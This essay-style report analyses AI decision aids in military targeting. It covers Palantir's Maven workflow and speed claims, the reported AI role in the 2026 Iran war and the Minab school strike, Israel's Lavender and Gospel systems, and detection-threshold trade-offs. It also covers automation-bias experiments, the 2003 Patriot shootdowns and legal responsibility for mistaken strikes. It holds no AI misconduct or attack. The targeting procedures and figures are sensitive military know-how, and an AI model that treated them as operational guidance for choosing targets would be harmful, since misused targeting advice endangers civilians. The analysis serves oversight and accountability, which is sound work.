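Officials also described the Pentagon's dependence in contradictory ways. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. On the same afternoon, Trump wrote of its technology, "We don’t need it, we don’t want it". If the Pentagon did not need Claude, the company's limits barely constrained it. The six-month phase-out suggests that the Pentagon did depend on Claude but expected that to end soon. By early May it had agreements with several other suppliers, which made the argument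 from a scarcity of suppliers much weaker.

Punishing a supplier for limiting military use could leave the Pentagon with few suppliers again. TechNet warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. If some leave, those that remain will have more bargaining power over the Pentagon. The companies have an interest in giving this warning, and so far the large contracts have attracted more developers than the dispute has visibly driven away.

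### A government that changes the law

Suppose a contract with the Pentagon forbids using a model to build profiles of Americans from purchased data, a practice that no law addresses when the parties sign. A year later, Congress debates the practice in public and passes an act that expressly allows the Pentagon to build such profiles to find foreign agents, with a judge reviewing each programme. The contract still bars the Pentagon from using the model for this purpose.

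The democratic argument is much stronger after the vote. Before it, the Pentagon could say at most that nobody had prohibited the profiles. Now elected representatives have considered the practice and approved it. Amodei can no longer complain that the law has not caught up, because it now covers the practice, though in a way he dislikes. Anthropic could still refuse on grounds of conscience, since it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, according to Military Times. But it could no longer claim to be filling a gap until Congress acted.

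The vote barely affects the other two arguments. It does not make the model better at telling a foreign agent from a student with foreign friends, so a limit based on error rates would be as justified as before. The Pentagon also knew about the prohibition when it signed the contract, so the tool has not failed unexpectedly. The Pentagon can buy a different model or ask the developer to change the term.

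Suppose instead that Congress does nothing and the Pentagon's lawyers write a secret opinion concluding that an old statute already permits the profiles. An any-lawful-use clause would let the Pentagon rely on this opinion as it would on the act of Congress, at least until a court disagreed. Michael's description of bills, signatures and regulations doesn't fit this case, because the public has had no chance to object. A fixed prohibition is most valuable here, because to use AI for the profiles the Pentagon would have to persuade someone outside the government or switch to another supplier's model.

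A law that allows the Pentagon to build profiles doesn't require any company to help, just as a law that permits a war doesn't require every manufacturer to sell weapons for it. If Congress believes that suppliers' limits are incompatible with national defence, it can pass another law requiring developers to drop them, which the developers can challenge in court. Officials who base their case on democratic authority have good reason to prefer this route, because elected representatives would then have to vote on the limits.

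## How units turn model outputs into action

The brigade's staff decide each morning what to do with the site ranking, within the limits that the contract and the approving officials have set. Several people consider a ranked site before anyone attacks it, and each has a different power to stop or change the attack.

### From a ranked site to a strike

Suppose the walled depot is again third on the list of forty. The table shows how a typical headquarters would handle it. Armed forces divide this work in different ways, and in a small unit one officer may do several of the jobs.

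| Step | What happens to the depot | Who may accept, change or discard it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection or summary | The software marks trucks in the video, summarises the messages and ranks the depot third | An analyst may correct a label, rewrite the summary or ignore the site |
| Nomination | The analyst proposes the depot as a target and writes down the reasons | The head of the intelligence cell may forward the proposal, return it or drop it |
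| Checking | Other staff compare the proposal with separate intelligence and with the no-strike list, which covers places such as hospitals and schools | They may reject the depot, correct its description or ask for another drone flight |
| Legal advice | A military lawyer considers whether the depot is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive | The lawyer may object or suggest conditions, but normally advises and does not decide |
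| Approval | A commander weighs the evidence, the advice and the available weapons | The commander may approve, refuse, postpone or set conditions, such as a smaller bomb. If the expected civilian harm is high, the decision may belong to someone more senior |
| Strike | An aircrew or artillery unit attacks | The crew may break off, and must do so if it becomes clear that the target is civilian |

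Several people can stop the strike, which is strong protection if each of them examines something new. But people at later steps may rely on the written nomination instead of the video, and the analyst's doubts can disappear as others shorten the wording. The analyst writes that the depot "may hold ammunition". The head of the cell shortens this to "suspected ammunition depot", and the commander's slide has "ammunition depot". Nobody has lied, but the lawyer's otherwise sound advice now assumes that the depot holds ammunition, which the analyst said only was possible.

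A language model's summary is harder to correct than a detection. If the software condenses 200 intercepted messages into three sentences and leaves out the two messages that mention a bakery, nothing on the screen shows the omission. The analyst has the authority to rewrite the summary, but she has to open the original messages to discover that it needs rewriting.

A decision to discard a site can also get lost. If the analyst recognises the bakery and skips the depot without recording why, the depot may be back on the list tomorrow, when someone else is on duty. A note that the trucks carry flour would prevent this, but only if she leaves it where the next analyst or the software will find it.

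### What Maven shows, and to whom

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts most of these steps into one program. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a shared map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

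When a user selects a target marked with a box, an algorithm proposes and ranks weapons in the area, which the user can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a procedure involving several people in the version of Maven that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop. Intelligence analysts review the images that the software highlights, the chain of command considers the request, and a firing unit attacks if it is approved. Maven can also show users different data and controls according to their role or clearance. Whoever assigns those roles has a good deal of authority over targeting, since a careless setting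 could let the same person nominate a target and approve it.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, users can also ask questions about files they have uploaded, and build and release their own tools without writing code.

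Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said it had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He said the Pentagon was extending it to all its commands and the National Guard Bureau. The 100,000 figure covers everyone with access, so it doesn't show how many of them work on targets.

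Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered on 9 March 2026 that Maven become a program of record, with stable long-term funding in the defence budget, by the end of September. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says he moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to the Pentagon's AI office and gave future contracting to the Army. A commander who wants a Maven setting changed may therefore depend on the AI office for oversight, the Army for the contract and Palantir for the code.

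### What the speed figures measure

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of 18th Airborne Corps exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated American cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

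The comparison is fairly good evidence that a small staff can process many targets, but poor evidence that they would choose the right ones in a war, because it measures output and staffing, and the organisers of an exercise know which practice targets are real. Some of the interviewees had also helped build the system.

Another common figure is 1,000 an hour. According to Probasco, army leaders hoped that firing units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In March 2026 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. A recommendation takes much less effort than a decision. If a cell of 20 people had to make 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds each from two people.

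The largest claims have the least support. An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS gives no method for either number. CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it cites measurements only of speed and staffing.

Faster software could plausibly improve judgement. Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data gives analysts more time to check it. But a commander can also use that time to process more targets, and how the commander uses the time probably affects civilians more than the software's speed does.

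### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. According to Harper, Stanley said in September that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These totals also depend on how many aircraft and missiles were available, so they do not measure the software's contribution alone.

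Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, confirmed in March that his staff used advanced AI tools. He said the tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he did not identify the tools. The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports that he said at a Pentagon briefing in April that humans were "always in the loop".

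Stanley gave more detail at a Palantir conference on 12 March. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that he said Maven combined information on enemy positions, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action that included the direction of attack and the munitions. Officials have therefore confirmed that AI helped organise intelligence and plan attacks. Their assurances about human decisions would be more informative if they included how many recommendations people rejected, or how long people spent on each.

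Reports differ on Claude's role in targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The two reports may differ partly because they define "target" differently. If Claude flags a building and an analyst then nominates it, one writer may credit Claude and another the analyst. The Times account fits better with how Maven works, since much of the detection comes from computer vision.

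The war's worst known targeting error occurred on its first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The land had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground.

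According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database, so the correction never reached the people who chose targets seven years later. The order for an overwhelming opening assault had also shortened the time for finalising targets.

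Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's investigation, reports that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI because they expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said that people caused the error. It adds that a reviewer with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, unless someone compared new satellite images with old ones.

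These accounts are compatible. If staff expected Maven to catch outdated records and Palantir did not consider that its job, nobody was responsible for the check. Everyone in the chain may have had the authority to reject the school as a target, but no one who had the 2019 note was also assigned to look for it. After the attack, Palantir built tools to recheck intelligence and identify reasons to disqualify a target. These tools may well prevent similar errors, but they also give Palantir, as the integrator, more influence over which warnings a commander sees.

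Most of this rests on what unnamed officials told journalists about an unpublished investigation, and the public reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. In March, lawmakers were asking whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had checked, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings at least until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both chambers of Congress were considering provisions to obtain the report.

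### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's best-known targeting systems came largely from inside its own military. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that also stored intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud, developed Lavender, which reportedly identifies people. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The military had no outside developer that could negotiate usage restrictions or refuse an update. Intelligence officers could build a system, judge its accuracy and use it within one organisation.

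Much of what is known about Lavender comes from an investigation that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. He interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The Israeli army answered in a statement that the Guardian published.

| Question | What the officers said | What the army said |
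|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | It rates people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack |
| How accurate is it? | Staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found about 90% correct | The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one |
| Who allowed wider use? | The army did, about two weeks into the war, after that check | Analysts must examine each target independently |
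| How long did the review take? | About 20 seconds in some cases, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Procedures require an individual assessment of each attack |

The first column of answers is testimony from anonymous officers who all spoke to the same journalist. But they were describing their own work, and some of what they said reflected badly on them. No document setting out the accuracy check or the permission has become public. The army's official statements are good evidence of its rules but poor evidence of how officers used the lists of names.

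A recorded lecture from 2023 also makes the army's broadest denial hard to accept. In it, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described using machine learning to find more members of a militant group from a few known ones. The army may have meant that no software makes the final identification. In June 2024 it made a narrower claim: its tools help analysts review information, are not the sole basis for deciding whom to attack, and do not select targets by themselves. The officers' account of a brief human check does not contradict all of this.

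The official record on the Gospel is clearer. The army wrote on its website in November 2023 that the system produces targets at a fast pace by giving recommendations to a human researcher, with the aim of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. This is an odd goal for a human check, because constant agreement could mean either that the software is excellent or that the researcher has stopped examining its recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the army, measured the system by its output, as the Americans did with Scarlet Dragon. He said the army once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 in a day.

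The reported 90% is the share of checked selections that staff considered correct, so it doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed. Abraham's sources said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. If one in ten was marked wrongly, that would be up to 3,700 people, although the army did not attack everyone on the list. With a sample of 300, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13% through chance alone.

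Whether a person was marked correctly also depended on how the army defined a Hamas operative. One officer said the number of people marked kept changing with the definition, and that a broader one brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Another said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought that this had been a serious decision, and that senior officers did not make such decisions.

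### The alert threshold

Software that scores people or sites needs an alert threshold, the score at which it flags one for attention. As with the Navy's mine-hunting model, a lower threshold finds more real targets but also produces more false alarms. Choosing the threshold determines which people and buildings the staff will consider attacking, even though it can look like a technical setting.

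Suppose the site-ranking model scores 10,000 sites, 100 of them military and 9,900 civilian. At a low threshold it detects 90% of the military sites and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. At a high threshold it detects 70% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Military sites flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Military sites missed | 10 | 30 |
| Civilian sites flagged | 495 | About 50 |
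| All flagged sites | 585 | About 120 |
| Share of flagged sites that are military | 15% | 59% |

At the low threshold, five out of six flags are wrong, because the 5% false alarm rate applies to 99 times as many sites as the detection rate does. Moving from the high threshold to the low one finds 20 more military sites but also flags about 445 more civilian ones, or about 22 false alarms for each extra real target.

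The threshold also determines how long analysts can spend on each site. If six analysts each have ten hours for reviews, they can spend 30 minutes per site at the high threshold but only about six at the low one. Suppose, generously, that they catch nine out of ten false alarms in either case and never reject a real target. Following the same procedure, they would nominate 70 military sites and 5 civilian ones at the high threshold, and 90 military sites and about 50 civilian ones at the low threshold.

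No calculation can establish which setting is right. A low threshold may be worth the work if the missed sites are rocket launchers aimed at a city, but probably isn't if they are empty barracks. It is also easier to defend when a flag leads only to a drone flight than when it leads to a nomination. Commanders are there to make this kind of judgement, which requires comparing the harm from missing a launcher with the harm from attacking a bakery.

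The developer is nevertheless likely to set the first threshold, because software needs a default. The developer has run the tests and knows how detection and false alarms change with each setting. But it may not know how many analysts the brigade has or what a flag will lead to, and it can't know how common military sites are where the brigade is fighting. If only 10 of the 10,000 sites were military, the same model at the same low threshold would flag about 509 sites, and fewer than 2% of them would be military.

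The approving authority can see the test results, apply one standard to every brigade, and is under less pressure to produce targets. But it approves the system once for many places, and it would be too slow to adjust the threshold whenever a unit moved.

The unit has the local knowledge. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their forces may use a decision aid, and that they prepare their forces to adapt the software's settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. This gives the choice to someone with authority over the operation. But a commander who is short of targets can get more by lowering the threshold, and the new entries on the list will look just like the old ones. The Israeli officer who added 1,200 names described a similar temptation.

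It seems better to divide control of a model's detection threshold among the developer, the approving authority and the brigade commander than to give it all to one of them. The developer should supply the detection and false alarm rates at several thresholds and should not change the default without notice. The approving authority should set the lowest threshold that units may use for each purpose, with a higher minimum for nominating targets than for planning drone flights. The brigade commander should choose a threshold within those limits and record it in writing, and individual analysts should not be able to change it.

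The approving authority's limit should also specify the minimum share of flags that must prove to be military when staff check a random sample by hand. With only a fixed score as the limit, the list could become much less accurate when the brigade moved to a quieter region, and checking against a required share would reveal this. The people checking the sample need enough time and separate evidence, or they may only confirm the model's output.

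A commander under rocket fire could object that this procedure protects civilians near the enemy's launchers but puts people near the brigade at greater risk. The procedure allows for this, because she could use a low threshold to send drones and then nominate only what they confirm. If there is no time even for a drone flight, a more senior commander could permit a lower threshold for nominations for a stated number of hours, taking responsibility for the extra false alarms before anyone acts on them.

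Some thresholds are hard to find because they are not listed as a number in a settings menu. Somebody decided that the brigade's ranking should show forty sites, and that cutoff is a threshold. Probasco reports that Maven's users can choose which algorithms to apply, and this choice may greatly change how many sites are flagged. With a language model, the wording of a request can set the threshold. An analyst who asks for "any site that might be military" will probably get a longer and less reliable list than one who asks for sites with strong evidence, and she may not realise that she has made a choice that belongs to the commander.

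Published accuracy figures rarely help a commander decide. Livingstone gives Maven's success rate at identifying objects as roughly 60%. A commander can't tell from that figure whether most of the yellow boxes on the screen are right without also knowing the false alarm rate at the same setting and roughly how common real targets are.

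## Whether human review catches a model's errors

An inaccurate model does less harm if a person catches its mistakes, and most rules for military AI assume that someone will. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" human judgement, and British project teams can count human review as a safeguard when they rate a model's risk. Neither rule offers much protection unless the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones.

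### What a reviewer needs

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, called human control effective only where soldiers, and not the automated system, make the final decision. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air defence system for decades, added that "uncritical acquiescence" to the system's recommendations does not qualify. To meet that standard, an analyst who reviews the depot's third place in the site ranking needs four things:

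- Independent information: she needs evidence that the model has not already selected or interpreted, such as the original messages or a new drone flight. From the model's summary alone, she can tell whether its reasoning is consistent but not whether it is true.
- Time: she needs long enough to examine that evidence, which the 20 seconds reported for some Lavender reviews would not allow.
- Competence: she must know what deliveries to a bakery look like, and in what conditions the model tends to fail.
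- Freedom to reject: she must be able to turn the site down without first proving the model wrong, and without damaging her career.

An analyst may have formal authority to reject a site but not feel free to use it. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* argues that a commander who trusts his own judgement and gets it wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the software can say he used the most advanced tool available. Demand for targets adds to the pressure. A former senior military official told Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) that about two weeks into a conflict, forces start to exhaust their prepared target lists and demand more.

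The information condition is the easiest to overlook, because software may filter out the alternatives before a commander sees them. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this a "triage trap". A commander who sees only one target can refuse it but can't compare it with the others, however much time he has.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It leads people to act on wrong advice or to miss something because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

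*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

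Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer on good advice can correct an error, so the results are better evidence of who defers to AI than of how much harm deference does.

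Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets still switched to a wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials, and civilians in 18.2%.

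The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This comparison is doubtful because, judging by the number of trials, they seem to have counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the participant had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

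The brigade's analyst may defer more often than the cadets did. They committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and they could check the advice against a guide to aircraft shapes. She sees the ranking first and has no picture showing what is inside the depot.

Experienced professionals can defer far more. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

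| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion* points out that these figures do not carry over directly to ordinary practice, since the product was simulated. The early run of correct suggestions is realistic, though, because users would also come to trust a good military model before it made a mistake.

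People defer to language models in a similar way. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw a model's two candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the model was right, their accuracy was 17.4 percentage points higher than people's without help. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 5.3 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants caught few of the model's errors, though on average its wrong answers did not make them less accurate than people without help.

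### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at those it identifies as threats. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. These were two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war.

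The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight for the crew. They queried the aircraft's identification system but got no reply, though it should have answered automatically that the aircraft was friendly. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had complied with the rules for self-defence.

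The crew had almost none of the information or training that a reviewer needs. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them identify the Tornado. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. The British board of inquiry also blamed classification criteria that were too broad for the threat from Iraq, weak rules of engagement, poor planning of aircraft routes, misleading instructions and a fault in the Tornado's own identification system. It did not list individual operator error as a cause.

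Commanders then kept the launchers on standby as a check, so the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

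US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken a US Navy jet for an Iraqi missile (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). Agreement between three groups adds little confirmation if all of them are reacting to the same false track.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not stopped the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair. The board also strongly criticised the training and thought that such a deadly system needed better trained crews. Operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but according to Hawley, operator training never covered this.

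The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed unreliable identification equipment, poor data sharing between air defence systems, and a largely automatic operating mode suited to heavy missile attacks. The war in Iraq involved only nine missile engagements but some 41,000 coalition flights. With so many friendly flights, even a very small chance of misclassifying each one could lead to a shootdown.

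The same board judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The system engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. More hesitant crews might have spared the Tornado but let a missile through.

### When a model reduces total error

People also make fatal mistakes by overruling machines. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

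Supporters of decision aids can also point to a US Air Force experiment in which the best of several AI tools produced battle plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). However, a force may end up buying one of the other tools. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* is more cautious and reports that some outputs were hallucinations, meaning things the model had made up.

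A model can reduce total error even if its users rely on it too much. Suppose an analyst working alone judges 80% of sites correctly. With the model, she correctly judges 95% of the sites it gets right but only 30% of those it gets wrong.

| Model's accuracy | Analyst alone | Analyst with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 88.5% | 90% |
| 70% | 80% | 75.5% | 70% |

The better model helps the reviewer despite her severe automation bias, while the worse one leaves her less accurate than she was alone. Her accuracy is the same with or without the model when it is right about 77% of the time. Because the effect depends on how often the model is right, the experiments can't show whether a decision aid does more good than harm. The researchers made the advice wrong in about half of the aircraft rounds and 30% of the later mammograms, which is useful for studying deference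 but may be far from a real system's error rate.

With the better model, the analyst's review lowers accuracy from 90% to 88.5%, because she overrules some correct answers. That isn't enough reason to remove her, because all errors count equally in these percentages, and she may be especially good at catching the ones that would kill civilians.

A fair test would compare analysts alone, the model alone, and analysts with the model on the same sites, with independent evidence of what each site was. The share of military sites and the time per site would have to match real operations. The testers should count missed military sites separately from civilian sites wrongly nominated as targets. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of a military targeting aid in an experiment, so such a test is feasible. Nobody appears to have published one for Maven.

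The comparison must also include the number of targets, because a model can lower the error rate and still put more civilian sites at risk. If the brigade nominates 20 sites a day without the model and 10% are wrong, it makes two wrong nominations a day. If it nominates 100 with the model and 4% are wrong, it makes four.

### Remedies for over-reliance

Training is the most common proposal, and the evidence for it is mixed. The West Point cadets did better than civilians, but the researchers did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets were also better at the task itself, getting 77% correct during practice against the civilians' 52%. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could even make people rely on it more, although they measured what people already knew, not the effect of teaching them.

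After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army taught Patriot operators to question the system's classifications and added training scenarios based on those incidents. It did not substantially lengthen the training, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Probasco and colleagues recommend examinations for people who use decision aids in lethal operations, and regular certification of their units. The examinations would be most useful if candidates had to catch plausible but wrong outputs.

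Warning people that an AI can make mistakes may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with a biased AI and then without it. The warning made them less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they worked without it.

There is less evidence that displaying the model's confidence helps. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared unaided raters with raters given various kinds of AI help. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgement had about 54% lower odds of answering correctly than unaided raters. With a confidence score added, the odds were still about 47% lower. Raters who saw only the model's judgement did not do significantly worse than unaided raters, so a persuasive explanation may do more harm than a judgement alone. A confidence score can help only if it tends to be lower when the model is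 wrong and the user acts on the difference.

There is better evidence for using a second source, provided it is independent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same over-reliance. Similarly, the brigade could ask one analyst what the trucks at the depot are carrying before she sees the ranking. This would take too long for forty sites, but not for the few that the cell wants to nominate. The Tornado inquiry also thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew. But a second model trained on similar data could make the same mistake as the first.

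A forced delay helps if new information arrives in the meantime. The inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting may be fatal if the missile is real. An analyst who must wait five minutes before accepting the depot gains much less from the delay if there is only the same summary to read.

Some designers make users answer a question before accepting an AI's output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this in AI-assisted writing. Participants asked about the assumptions in the plan were the least accurate at judging whether the AI's work contained errors, worse even than those asked nothing. Participants asked "what if" questions were the most accurate. An armed force should therefore test the wording of such questions before making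 them compulsory.

Whichever remedy a force chooses, it can measure whether its reviewers catch errors. During an exercise, the brigade could add ten known civilian sites to the ranking without telling the analysts, then count how many they reject. If they reject only two, the commander knows not to rely on their review to keep civilian sites off the target list. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users. The former official it interviewed thought the rush to deploy the models might be why.

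## Who answers for harm

Suppose the brigade's model ranks a clinic third among forty possible targets and labels it a probable ammunition depot, because trucks bring fuel and medical supplies there at night. An analyst nominates the site, the commander approves the attack, and the strike kills eleven patients and nurses. People who ask who is "responsible" may want compensation, a prosecution, a resignation or only an admission, and different rules govern each.

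### Five forms of responsibility

| Form | Who answers | What someone has to show | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The country whose forces attacked | Its forces broke an international obligation, whether or not anyone meant to | Compensation, an apology, a change in practice |
| Command responsibility | A commander | Subordinates committed crimes, and the commander knew or should have known but did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them | Conviction |
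| Individual criminal guilt | The person who committed the crime or helped with it | The act, together with the required knowledge or intent | Conviction |
| Civil liability | Usually a company | It broke a legal duty, and this caused the harm | Damages |
| Political and career accountability | Officials and officers | No fixed standard | A reprimand, dismissal, impeachment |

The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare, which the United States has ratified, makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do in war. The government therefore can't pass responsibility for the strike on the clinic to the developer, because its own soldiers nominated, approved and attacked the site. But a mistaken attack doesn't always break the law. The state may have broken no rule if the staff did everything feasible to verify the target and the clinic still looked like a depot, though it probably broke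 one if a drone was free to fly over in daylight and nobody sent it.

The analyst is unlikely to be a war criminal. The crime of attacking civilians normally requires intent, and she believed she was nominating a depot. Courts differ on whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, is enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for this crime, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, which may involve only negligence. An analyst who accepted the ranking in ten seconds could be guilty of dereliction but nothing more serious.

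Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime. If the analyst made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. The commander still answers for her own decision to approve the strike, and her position worsens if she knowingly let her staff work without ever opening the evidence.

Military discipline can damage a person's career even when no court would convict them. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command announced the following April that 16 service members had received administrative discipline. None faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who then led the command, said the crew had not known that the building was a hospital. He also said that the term "war crimes" typically applies to intentional acts.

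### Where the fault lay

The same strike on the clinic could have several causes.

| Fault | Who could best have prevented it | How it affects responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Training data: the developer's examples included hardly any clinics with night deliveries | The developer, and testers who could have added such clinics | The families have their best case against the developer. The commander has a good defence unless someone warned her |
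| Integration: the integrator did not connect the no-strike list, so the screen showed no warning | The integrator, and the officials who accepted the system | The civil claim moves to the integrator, since the model worked as its developer intended |
| Threshold: the commander lowered it to get more targets | The commander, and whoever let her | She answers for the extra false alarms, especially if she knew how many to expect |
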